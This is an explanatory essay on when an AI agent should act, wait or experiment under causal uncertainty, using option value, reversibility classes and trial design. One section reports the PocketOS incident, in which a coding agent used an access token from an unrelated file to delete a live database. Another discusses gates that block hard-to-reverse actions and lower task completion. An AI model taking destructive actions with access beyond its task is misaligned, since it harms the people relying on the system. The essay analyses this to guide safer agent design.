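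The comparisons may also exaggerate the problem. Trials have sampling error of their own, and an emulation may study older patients, or patients who stop taking the drug sooner. Wang and Schneeweiss say that such differences are hard to separate from chance and confounding. An agent whose logs cover the same kinds of jobs it will handle in future avoids some of these problems, but not the confounding.

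Results from one field may not apply in another. Errors roughly cancelled out across the drug emulations but were strongly biased upwards in Facebook's data. In the Windows study, the same computers, records and methods gave the right answer for one outcome and overstated the effect on another. I would not use any of these error rates for the cache without some evidence from the company's own systems.

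### Measuring the bias in one's own records

A company that already runs trials can use them to correct its observational estimates. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on 2,226 advertising experiments to predict what a trial would find for a campaign that never had one. Decisions based on the model's predictions differed from decisions based on the trials for 8–12% of campaigns. With the usual industry method, which credits a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, decisions differed for 12–20%.

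This approach needs many trials of similar actions. The full model explained 88% of the variation between campaigns in effects per dollar, but a model trained on only 50 experiments explained 37%. Accuracy also fell by 25 percentage points when the model predicted results for travel companies after training only on other industries.

Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, propose a method that needs fewer trials. They start from an earlier result that observational studies add nothing to a trial if nothing is known about their bias. Estimating the average bias from the same studies makes matters worse, because it shrinks the stated uncertainty without changing the estimated effect. They therefore propose studying actions known to have no effect. Any effect that appears in the records of these actions must be bias or sampling error, so a collection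 of such cases shows how large the bias tends to be.

The cache agent could look for settings that engineers chose job by job but that cannot affect success, such as how a job appears on a dashboard. Suppose jobs with these settings turned on did better by an average of 15 points, and this bias had a standard deviation of 10 points across settings. The agent would subtract 15 points from the cache's raw difference of 20. With 1,000 logged jobs and no other information, it would estimate a gain of five points, with a standard error of about 10.4 points and a 68% chance that the cache helps.

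If the agent then ran a trial with 100 jobs per arm, it should give the corrected estimate from the logs about 29% of the weight. Without the correction, the right weight depended on a bias the agent could not measure. The new figure is reliable only if engineers chose the harmless settings much as they chose which jobs to cache. If they thought carefully about the cache but set the dashboard display out of habit, the two biases could differ considerably.

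## Whether being able to undo an action justifies trying it

An agent that cannot estimate the bias in its records could turn the cache on anyway and turn it off again if more jobs fail. Whether that is sensible depends on how much being able to turn it off limits the harm. Economists have studied a similar question for irreversible projects, such as building on wild land.

### The value of keeping an option open

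Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, recognised a flaw in the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits. If a project is irreversible and its effects will become clearer later, postponing it can be best even when its expected net benefit is positive, because the decision-maker can use the new information before committing. Economists call this advantage of waiting option value.

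Suppose the cache agent's jobs arrive in two equal batches, and the agent will learn θ, the cache's effect, between them. Its prior for θ is uniform from −0.44 to 0.56, so it expects the cache to add 0.06 successes per job. Each figure below is the sum of the expected gains per job in the two batches.

- If turning the cache on were irreversible, doing so now would gain 0.06 in each batch, or 0.12 in total.
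- If the agent waits, it gains nothing in the first batch. In the second, it uses the cache only if θ is positive, for an expected gain of E[max(θ, 0)] = 0.1568.
- If the agent can turn the cache off again at no cost, acting now gains 0.06 in the first batch and 0.1568 in the second, or 0.2168 in total.

The agent should therefore wait if the action is irreversible and act at once if it is reversible. If it acts irreversibly, it gains 0.06 from the first batch but cannot remove the cache if it turns out to do harm. The expected loss from being unable to remove it is 0.1568 − 0.06 = 0.0968, which exceeds the gain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) treats this loss as a tax on irreversible action, set so that a decision-maker who ignored the prospect of learning would still make the right choice.

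The ranking is the same for an agent that has no prior and uses minimax regret. Its largest regret is 0.88 if it acts irreversibly, 0.56 if it waits and 0.44 if it acts reversibly on every job.

But being able to turn the cache off doesn't by itself justify turning it on, because switching it off later prevents further losses without recovering jobs that have already failed. The agent with the pessimistic triangular prior expects to lose about 0.107 successes per job in the first batch if it tries the cache, and to gain about 0.059 in the second once it knows θ. If it will learn θ either way, waiting is worth 0.059 and trying the cache is worth −0.048.

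### Option value and the value of information

The expected loss from being stuck, 0.0968, is also the value of perfect information per future job from the earlier section on experiments. As Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Arrow and Fisher's option value is the value of information to someone who has not yet acted and can still choose.

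Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that this number is only part of the value of waiting. An agent that waits can still turn the cache on for the second batch even if it learns nothing, and that chance is worth 0.06. The full value of waiting is 0.0968 + 0.06 = 0.1568, which is more than the 0.12 from acting now, so the agent should wait. If it compared only 0.0968 with 0.12, it would wrongly act.

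Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a second measure in the 1990s by treating an investment opportunity like a financial option. It is the value that the right to postpone adds to the better choice between acting now and never acting. For the cache, that is 0.1568 − 0.12 = 0.0368. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger shows that they coincide only in special cases.

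The smaller number is also the value of information for the decision as a whole. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this concept from option value. An agent that knew it would never learn θ would turn the cache on now and expect 0.12. The prospect of learning θ raises the best expected result to 0.1568.

### Waiting without learning

The case for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more, which the OECD lists in its work on cost-benefit analysis. Fisher says that without the opportunity to learn, nothing is gained by postponing.

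The table gives the value of each choice under three assumptions about how the agent learns θ.

| | Learns θ whatever it does | Never learns θ | Learns θ only by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, irreversibly | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wait | 0.1568 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Act now, reversibly | 0.2168 | 0.12 | 0.2168 |

When waiting brings no information, an agent that waits gives up the first batch's expected gain and then faces the same decision with the same beliefs. Acting is then better than waiting, even if the action is irreversible. The cache agent is often in this position, because it can never learn θ from more logs of the engineers' choices.

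The last column slightly overstates the benefit of acting, because caching every job would not reveal the success rate without the cache. The agent could instead cache a random half of the first batch, or switch the cache on and off over time. Caching half would gain 0.03 in the first batch and 0.1568 in the second, for a total of 0.1868, still well above the alternatives.

Having to act to learn reverses the earlier answer for the agent with the pessimistic prior. Waiting now gains nothing, since it would leave the cache off in both batches. Caching half of the first batch loses about 0.053 per job, and knowing θ gains about 0.059 per job in the second. Trying the cache is therefore barely worthwhile if the batches are the same size and clearly worthwhile if many more jobs will follow. The agent should test the cache even though it expects harm, but only because it can stop using the cache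 afterwards.

### Reversibility as a cost

CIVeX treats reversibility as a yes-or-no question, but undoing an action usually takes some time or money. Suppose that turning the cache off after the first batch costs the equivalent of r successes per job in the second. The agent would then put up with a slightly harmful cache and turn it off only if it did more harm than r. For r up to 0.44, acting now is worth

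0.12 + (0.44 − r)²/2

With r = 0, this is 0.2168, as before, and with r = 0.44 it falls to 0.12, the value of an irreversible action. If the agent will learn θ either way, acting now is better than waiting when r is below about 0.17. With r = 0.25, for example, the agent should wait, even though the action would pass a yes-or-no test of reversibility. If the agent can learn θ only by acting, it should act whatever r is.

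The attempt to undo the action might also fail. If the attempt doesn't itself reduce the payoff but works only with probability p, acting now is worth 0.12 + 0.0968p, which is better than waiting if p is above about 38%.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define reversibility in terms of a budget, k, for actions that can have several outcomes. They distinguish two forms:

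- An action is weakly reversible within k if, after every possible outcome, at least one route back to the starting point costs k or less. The agent may need luck to complete that route.
- An action is strongly reversible within k if the agent has a plan that always leads back and never costs more than k.

Their example is a shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within 1, because the agent can remove the item or, if it has sold out, search again. To undo an order that has shipped, the agent has to return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart, for a total of 12. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it. The agent will eventually succeed if every attempt has a real chance of success, but the cost has no upper limit. Placing the order is therefore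 weakly reversible within 12 but not strongly reversible within any budget.

This difference is common in benchmark planning problems. Canonaco and colleagues analysed 1,871 actions and found a possible way back for 900, but a plan with a limited worst-case cost for only 383. For another 506, they found plans that must eventually succeed but have no upper limit on cost. Their restricted search could have missed lower-cost plans, and 813 actions remained unclassified.

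For the cache agent, a strong budget below 0.17 would justify acting now. A weak budget of the same size would not, because it gives only the budget needed if recovery happens to succeed, not the probability that it will. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent consider asking a human before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget.

Their definition can also be too strict, because it requires returning to the exact starting point. A customer who regrets an order seldom needs the item back in the cart. Cancelling the order costs 1 and returning the item costs 10, so the most this customer can lose is 10 rather than an unlimited amount.

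### Testing whether an action can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and applies these classes to 536 software tools that agents can use.

| Class | What recovery involves | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 |
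| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | 115 |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition, because people may already have read it.

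By these labels, 57% of the tools that change anything are irreversible and only 15% are exactly restorable. Even these figures may be optimistic, because when Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 R1 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only two tools in the sample were rated R1. The review matched the original labels for 75 of 148 tools and put 67 in a higher class. Neither set of ratings is independent, so the disagreement mainly shows how hard it is to classify a tool from its description.

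The recovery tests are more informative. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague later edited a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored a saved copy of the original. In all four versions of the test, this removed the agent's change but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the changes kept the colleague's work, but when both edits affected the same line, a person had to decide. Similarly, in a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added.

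Other tests found that an undo command can work in one situation and fail in another. In Git, a system that tracks changes to code, the documented way to undo a saved change normally worked, but during a merge of two versions it restored the files and lost the record of the merge. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. A tool's name or a label such as "reversible" is therefore not enough to predict whether recovery will succeed. The tests were small and used artificial data, so they don't show how often recovery fails.

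Waghmare and Sufi also applied a gate based on the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs. The gate requires approval before any action in R2 or above. Once the agent has read data in a session, the gate also treats any tool that could send data to an outsider as irreversible, unless the recipient is on an approved list. In 29 runs, an attacker had achieved a goal and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have required approval for all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which requires approval before the agent writes anything, would have required it for 18.

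All 11 additional cases depended on treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked a person 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The extra coverage added few interruptions, although both rules would have asked about 1.6 times per run. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so it is unknown whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

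### The PocketOS deletion

A case from April 2026 shows the difference between restoring a system and undoing what happened to the people who relied on it. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. To fix it, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database.

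PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage.

Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion turned out to be reversible for the database itself, but the recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies. It may also have caused the same problem as in the file tests, since the recovered copy would lack any bookings entered after the deletion.

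For more than a day, nobody at PocketOS knew whether recovery was possible. If an agent had asked beforehand whether the deletion was reversible, the answer would have depended on how it planned to delete the volume. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

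With the delay, the data would have been much easier to recover, but the live system could still have gone down and stayed down until someone noticed. A budget for undoing an action should therefore include the harm that builds up before recovery is complete. Counting only the steps needed to restore the data will make such actions look far less harmful than they are.

### What developers tell agents to do

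Cursor's agent already had an instruction about irreversible steps. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. Crane says this matches Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own rules. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, because the agent sent its command to Railway, not Git. The agent wrote that deleting a volume was worse than anything the rule mentioned. Crane also cites Cursor's advice to require human approval for privileged operations.

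Railway's guidance relies less on the agent's judgment. Railway's assistant prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. According to Railway's documentation, one command for deleting stored files will not run if an AI agent invokes it. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast, and giving each access token only the permissions its task requires.

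An instruction works only if the agent recognises that a step is irreversible and then follows the instruction, whereas a delay built into the storage service works even when the agent is wrong about what it is deleting. In the PocketOS case, the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action, but a mistake of that kind would defeat any rule that relies on the agent to identify dangerous steps.

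In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a formal model of agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. Once an agent has taken a step that it cannot exactly reverse and that conflicts with the new request, better planning cannot avoid the resulting loss. The remedies are to change the tools so that more actions can be undone, or to do the irreversible steps last. Doing them last also gives the agent more time to learn whether they are a good idea, which is the source of option value.

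### When refusing is irreversible

Rules that block hard-to-reverse actions can prevent an agent from completing its tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that scores each action from 0 to 1 according to how well the agent could undo it, and blocks any action scoring below 0.8. They tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. For four of the weaker models, airline scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18. But the strongest model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and another model's retail score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so blocking some of the actions may have been worthwhile. The results still suggest that a fixed threshold suits agents that make many mistakes better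 than agents that make few.

Refusing to act can also have irreversible effects. The agent can turn the cache on tomorrow, but that won't recover the jobs that fail today because the cache is off. The two-batch example already includes this loss, which grows the longer the agent waits. If more than about 62% of the jobs arrive before the agent learns θ, it should turn the cache on immediately, even if it can never turn it off.

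The opportunity to act may disappear while the agent waits. Suppose the agent will learn θ between two equal batches, but the option to use the cache may be gone by then. The value of waiting is 0.1568 times the chance that the option remains. If the chance of losing it is above about 23%, acting now is better, even though the action can't be undone. An agent deciding whether to shut down a server during a suspected break-in may be in this position, because stolen data cannot be recalled.

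The OECD points out that both the benefits and the costs of a decision can be irreversible. A government that delays pollution controls may lose an ecosystem, while one that builds them spends money it cannot recover. Irreversibility then counts against both options, and the decision depends on which mistake would be worse and how likely each one is. An agent may also have a third option that avoids both losses. If a disk is about to fill up and stop a database, for example, the agent may be able to move old files to other storage instead of deleting them or letting the database fail, provided it checks that the copies are complete before removing the originals.

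## Which experiments can settle the decision, and what they cost

An agent that decides to gather evidence usually has several experiments to choose from. The cache agent could cache every job for a week, cache a random half of the jobs, encourage the engineers to use the cache more, or start recording job size. Only an experiment that could change the decision is worth running, so the agent should first work out the possible results of each one.

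### How far an experiment narrows the bounds

*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) ranks experiments by potency, the amount by which an experiment is guaranteed to narrow the bounds, whatever its result. If the bounds now have width W, and the widest they could be after experiment a is W(a), the potency of a is W − W(a).

Their simplest example has a treatment, an outcome (say, recovery) and a hidden common cause. In the data, 20% of people took the treatment and recovered, 10% took it and did not recover, 30% recovered without it, and 40% neither took it nor recovered. We don't know what share of people would recover with the treatment but not without it. They must be among the 20% who took it and recovered or the 40% who did neither, so their share lies between 0% and 60%.

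One possible experiment treats everyone in a sample and measures the recovery rate, p, which the data limit to between 0.2 and 0.9. The unknown share can't exceed p or 0.6. It also can't be below p − 0.5, because 50% of people recovered in the data, and anyone else who would recover with the treatment must have gone without it and needed it. The remaining width is therefore

- p, if p is at most 0.5;
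- 0.5, if p is between 0.5 and 0.6;
- 1.1 − p, if p is above 0.6.

The largest of these is 0.5, so the potency is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An experiment that withholds the treatment from everyone has the same potency. If the agent runs both, and r is the recovery rate without treatment, the share is between p − r and p − r + 0.4. The width is then at most 0.4, so the potency is 0.2. If each experiment costs 1, an agent with a budget of 1 can run either, and one with a budget of 2 should run both.

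The share stays uncertain even after both experiments because nobody can observe the same person with and without the treatment. The average effect is p − r, so running both experiments gives it exactly.

The next table shows the method's results for the cache's average effect, θ. The regret column is for an agent that then divides the jobs by minimax regret. The last column gives the value of the information to an agent that starts with independent uniform priors for q₁ and q₀, the unknown success rates from the first section.

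| What the agent learns | Potency | Can it settle the sign of θ? | Largest remaining regret | Value per future job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the cache off everywhere | 0.4 | Never | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Success rate with the cache on everywhere | 0.6 | If below 36% or above 76% | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| Both | 1 | Always | 0 | 0.059 |

Learning only the success rate without the cache can't show whether the cache helps or hurts, because every value that rate could take lies inside the range of possible rates with the cache. It can still change this agent's decision, because the agent expects a 62% success rate with the cache and would leave it off if it found a higher rate without it. Learning only the rate with the cache provides about four-fifths of the value of learning both rates, although its potency is three-fifths as high. Potency is a good way to compare experiments when the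 aim is a narrow range, but an agent with a decision to make should also calculate each experiment's value.

### Discarding experiments that cannot help

The number of possible experiments grows quickly. Maringgele and Etesami count 16,384 candidates in a graph with seven yes-or-no variables, and calculating the potency of even one can take minutes. Their algorithm therefore uses two quick checks to discard candidates.

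The first check is whether the experiment's result is already identified. If it is, every causal model that fits the graph and the data predicts the same result, so observing it rules out none of them. In the earlier two-cluster example, jobs had already been assigned to clusters at random, so a new experiment that did the same and left the caching to the engineers would only repeat data already in the logs.

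The second check starts from the hidden factors that matter for the effect, including any linked to them by shared hidden causes. If these factors can influence the experiment's outcome only through variables that the experiment fixes, the result provides no information about the effect. Suppose the hidden factor is job difficulty, which affects the electricity bill only through running time. An experiment that fixes running time and measures the bill would not help decide about the cache.

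In simulations, the two checks discarded an average of 74% of candidates on random graphs and 63% on 11 standard benchmark networks. On 26 small graphs, the checks took about six milliseconds per graph. Calculating the potency of every candidate took at least 7.4 hours in total, compared with 1.1 hours for only the candidates that remained after the checks.

An experiment that fails the first check adds nothing to any combination of experiments, so the algorithm can drop it permanently. One that fails only the second check could still contribute to a combination. Both checks assume that the graph is correct and that the distribution of the records is known exactly. With few records, an experiment whose result is identified could still make the estimate more precise.

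Maringgele and Etesami also applied the method to American health survey data on 5,833 people to study whether physical activity prevents diabetes. Given the data and their assumed graph, the effect of activity on the chance of avoiding diabetes could lie anywhere between −0.445 and 0.419. Learning the diabetes rate if everyone were active had a potency of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for the rate if everyone were inactive and 0.44 for the share of people who would get diabetes only if they were active. Learning that share together with the rate if everyone were inactive had a potency of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for learning it together with the rate if everyone were active. Choosing the best experiments one at a time can therefore produce a poor combination.

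If the third option showed that activity never causes diabetes, the effect would be between 0.074 and 0.419, which would settle its sign. But no trial can directly measure the share of people in whom activity causes diabetes. The method lets analysts include assumptions among the candidates and assign each a cost, and assuming that activity never causes diabetes is much like assuming that the cache never harms a job. The diabetes assumption is assigned half the cost of either trial, but that is little evidence of whether it is true.

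### Varying something other than the action

Sometimes experimenters cannot set the action itself. In *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022) give such variables an infinite cost and look for the lowest-cost set of other interventions that would identify the effect. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

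Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, use the example of cholesterol and heart disease. Researchers can't set a person's cholesterol level, but they can assign a diet. Suppose diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol. Hidden factors may link diet to both cholesterol and heart disease, but none links cholesterol directly to heart disease. Once the researchers control diet, the remaining relationship between cholesterol and heart disease is causal:

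P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, do(z))

Here x is cholesterol, y is heart disease and z is diet. In theory, putting everyone on the same diet would be enough, because the formula gives the same answer for any z. In practice, researchers would use several diets to get enough people at each cholesterol level.

In general, a surrogate experiment identifies an effect that the records do not if the surrogate influences the outcome only through the action and the effect is identified once the arrows into the surrogate are deleted. The cache fails the second condition if a hidden feature of the jobs directly influences both the engineers' choice and the jobs' success.

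A surrogate can still narrow the bounds in that case. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes encouragement designs, in which researchers randomise an incentive to take the action. In its example, they randomise financial rewards to vary how much people know about a retirement plan.

The cache agent could suggest caching to the engineers for a random half of jobs. If they cached 70% of the jobs with a suggestion and 10% of the others, the numbers would match the two-cluster example, and θ would again lie between −0.08 and 0.32. If they instead cached more than 80% of the jobs with a suggestion, the range would exclude zero.

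The agent would also learn that 74% of jobs succeed with a suggestion and 62% without one. If it can keep making suggestions after the experiment, it can gain those 12 percentage points without learning θ. An experiment on a variable the agent controls can therefore settle how to set that variable, even if it leaves the original question open.

When several partial experiments are possible, the agent must also divide its budget among them. In their Kenyan example, Epanomeritakis and Viviano compare trials of conditional cash transfers, unconditional cash transfers and an employment programme, each measuring a different part of the effect on schooling. Their method matched the accuracy of a standard allocation with a much smaller sample.

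### Collecting better records

Recording job size might be cheaper than running a trial. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, calculate how much less observational data are worth than data from a trial of the same size. They simulate a trial, then selectively remove participants so that the treated and untreated groups differ in age, for example. They reweight the remaining participants to correct the imbalance and recalculate the value of information.

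The value fell in both examples, and it fell further the more the groups differed. Reweighting removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on the few people whose treatment was unusual for people like them. In a simple model, an observational study needed about 180 people to match a trial of 100. In a model of chemotherapy side effects, it needed about 2,250 to match a trial of 1,000, while a standard correction for sample size would have given only 1,792. Observational data are therefore the better buy if each case costs less than about 56% of the price of a trial case in the first example, or 44% in the second.

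These figures assume that the study measures every confounder. If it doesn't, even an unlimited sample may not be enough. The method in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* detects this by considering every distribution that could plausibly have produced the records, calculating bounds on the effect for each, and keeping only the values that lie within all the bounds. If both positive and negative values remain, with high probability more records can't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

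For the cache, 50 logged jobs are enough to reach that conclusion. If they had the same proportions as the full logs, the range of effects shared by all the plausible bounds would be about −0.30 to 0.42. The agent could then stop collecting more records of the same kind.

### Who should be in a small trial

Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) show in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* that a very small pilot can lead to worse outcomes if its participants resemble the people the decision will affect, although researchers often recommend such a sample. In their model, a treatment must pass a significance test in the pilot to reach a larger trial, and another there to be adopted. They prove that with a small enough budget, the pilot should recruit only one type of participant. As the budget grows, the best sample approaches a representative one.

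A small pilot is likely to miss a real benefit, but less so if it includes only the type of job that benefits most. Suppose the cache raises success by ten points for light jobs and two points for heavy ones, and the pilot's standard error is 6.6 points for either sample. A pilot with equal numbers of each type has an expected gain of six points and passes a one-sided test at the 2.5% level about 15% of the time. A pilot with only light jobs passes about 33% of the time. The larger trial that follows can then identify treatments that help only the type in the pilot.

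Which type of participant to recruit depends on each type's expected benefit, how well its results predict the effect on everyone, and its cost per participant. Cost counts by its square root, so a type that costs four times as much needs to be only twice as promising to be an equally good choice.

Li and colleagues illustrated this with a programme that teaches students to see intelligence as something they can develop. They divided schools into six types and assumed that the programme would work best in schools with average results and supportive students. Recruiting only from those schools was the best design for pilots with fewer than 323 students. With more than 823 students, a representative sample was better than recruiting only from those schools, and with about 2,000 it was close to the best possible design.

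These thresholds depend on the assumed effects and on the use of significance tests. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier minimax-regret design for choosing participants, whose advice does not change with the budget in this way. They suggest the difference arises because the earlier design does not require significance. An agent that acts on the sign of its estimate alone should therefore not assume that a narrow pilot is best.

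### When there is only one system to test

Comparing cached with uncached jobs is misleading if the two groups compete for memory. A ride-hailing company has the same problem when it tests a new pricing method on some of a city's drivers, because those drivers' behaviour affects the others. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes how companies often treat the whole city as one unit, switch the new method on and off at random times, and compare the periods when it was on with those when it was off.

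Effects that carry over from one period to the next can bias this comparison. Suppose a full cache raises the success rate by five points, but filling it takes an hour and lowers the rate by 20 points during that time. The agent tosses a coin every two hours to decide whether the cache is on. Half of the "on" periods follow an "off" period and average −7.5 points, while the rest average +5. The estimate is therefore −1.25 points, and the agent would wrongly reject the cache. With ten-hour periods the estimate would be +3.75, but a two-week trial would have only 33 periods instead of 168, so chance would affect the estimate more. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the conflict between switching often and letting earlier effects fade as central to designing such trials.

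Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how much carry-over slows learning when the effects of past settings fade but never fully disappear. Without carry-over, the error can shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the trial's length. With carry-over, the usual comparison is only guaranteed to shrink it in inverse proportion to the cube root, so halving the error requires a trial eight times as long instead of four times.

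A common remedy is to discard the data from the start of each period. In the cache example, ignoring the first hour of every period gives the correct +5. But this can introduce a new bias if the discarded hours differ from the rest. Hu and Wager's alternative discards the first hour only when the setting has changed. When two consecutive periods have the same setting, it keeps the second period's first hour and gives it about twice the usual weight. This nearly restores the faster rate.

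The method assumes that earlier effects fade, so it does not suit actions whose effects build up or last. The result applies to conditions like those during the trial, so a test in December may not predict the effect in July. An agent can't use this design for an irreversible action because the design requires switching back.

### Learning while acting

A bandit, named after the slot machine, shifts cases towards the option that is doing better as results arrive, whereas a trial of fixed size does not. Thompson sampling, mentioned earlier, is one such method. Another calculates an upper confidence bound for each option, which is the highest success rate still plausible given the results so far, and picks the option with the highest bound. It therefore tries options that are doing well or that little is known about.

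Suppose a fixed trial runs 100 jobs per arm, another 10,000 jobs follow, and the cache lowers the success rate from 70% to 65%. The trial itself loses about five successes. It also has a 22% chance of picking the cache, which would lose 500 more, so the expected loss after the trial is 112. Most of the expected loss comes after the trial, when the agent has stopped learning. A bandit can reduce this loss because it can still correct an early mistake.

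A bandit's changing shares can create confounding, however. Suppose the cache has no effect, and 80% of jobs succeed in the morning but only 60% in the evening. After cached jobs happen to do well early on, a bandit raises their share from 50% in the morning to 90% in the evening. If equal numbers of jobs arrive in each half of the day, cached jobs succeed 67% of the time and uncached jobs 77%. An agent that pools these results would wrongly conclude that the cache does harm. Comparing jobs only with others from the same half of the day removes the error. Bandits also need results quickly, and Li and colleagues point out that in medicine and education, different institutions often run the successive trials, which limits how far one trial can adapt to another.

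Old records can help a bandit start faster. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (2025) finds that when backdoor adjustment is possible, cheap observational data reduce its algorithm's losses about as well as experimental data. With a hidden confounder, the same shortcut can be disastrous. Imagine an agent that counts its 10,000 logged jobs as its own experience and always chooses the option with the higher average. It starts with success rates of 80% for the cache and 60% without it. If the true rate with the cache is 65%, its average after m more cached jobs is

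(3,200 + 0.65m) / (4,000 + m)

This never falls below 0.65, so the agent never tries leaving the cache off, even though 70% of jobs would then succeed.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a safer way to transfer confounded records to a bandit, by using only the bounds that the records imply. Here the logs imply that the success rate without the cache is at most 76%. If the cache raises the success rate to 80%, the bandit can stop trying requests without it once it is confident that the cached rate is above 76%. If the cache does harm, the bounds don't rule out either option, and the bandit has to learn from its own trials.

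The agent can do even better if it can observe the missing factor once it starts acting. *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2025) studies this case, which would arise if the cache agent could see each job's size even though the old logs omitted it.

Before tossing the coin, the agent could also ask the engineers whether they would cache each job. Bareinboim and colleagues propose randomising in a way that takes such intentions into account. Unlike an ordinary trial, this would show the cache's effect separately for jobs the engineers would cache and jobs they would not, so the agent could tell whether to leave the decision to them.

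### Consent and harm

When the cases are people, a trial's participants bear its losses, and the benefits go mostly to others. If a treatment lowers the recovery rate by five percentage points, about five fewer people will recover in a trial that gives it to 100. Giving it untested to 10,000 people would mean about 500 fewer recoveries, but someone enrolled in the trial without their knowledge may not accept that comparison as a justification.

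Asking for consent addresses that objection but can limit what we can learn from the trial. Suppose 60% of people agree to take part, and the treatment raises their recovery rate by 20 points. If nothing is known about the others, the average effect on everyone could be from −28 to 52 points. That uncertainty matters if the treatment will be compulsory. If people will be free to refuse it, and those who accept resemble those who joined the trial, the result applies directly to them. An encouragement design also preserves the freedom to refuse, though it gives wider bounds.

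Researchers can also reduce harm by choosing who takes part. Li and colleagues note that some trials recruit the people most likely to benefit, partly for this reason, and that safety rules often exclude vulnerable groups. Those groups may then receive a treatment that nobody has tested on people like them.

### Do people object more to experiments than to untested policies?

*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People frequently rated an experiment comparing two policies as inappropriate, even when they considered it appropriate to impose either policy on everyone without a test. Some seemed to believe that imposing a policy on half of a population requires consent but imposing it on everyone does not. Others seemed to think that experts should already know what works.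 Neither belief fully explained the objections.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019) that comparing average ratings can make people seem averse to experiments. Suppose one person rates policy A five and policy B two, and another rates A two and B five. Each policy averages 3.5. If both people rate the experiment as highly as the policy they like less, the experiment averages two, although neither person dislikes experiments as such. In *Critical Condition* (2020), the same researchers found that people rated companies' experiments as no less acceptable than the worst policy in them.

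Heck and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare*, responded by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Some approved of both policies but objected to the experiment, which the averaging argument can't explain.

If people object to a trial because they dislike one of the policies, the organisation should reconsider that policy whether or not it runs the trial. If they object only to comparing the policies, avoiding the trial may spare the organisation criticism, but it leaves everyone subject to a policy whose effect nobody knows.

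## Whether current AI agents can make the choice themselves

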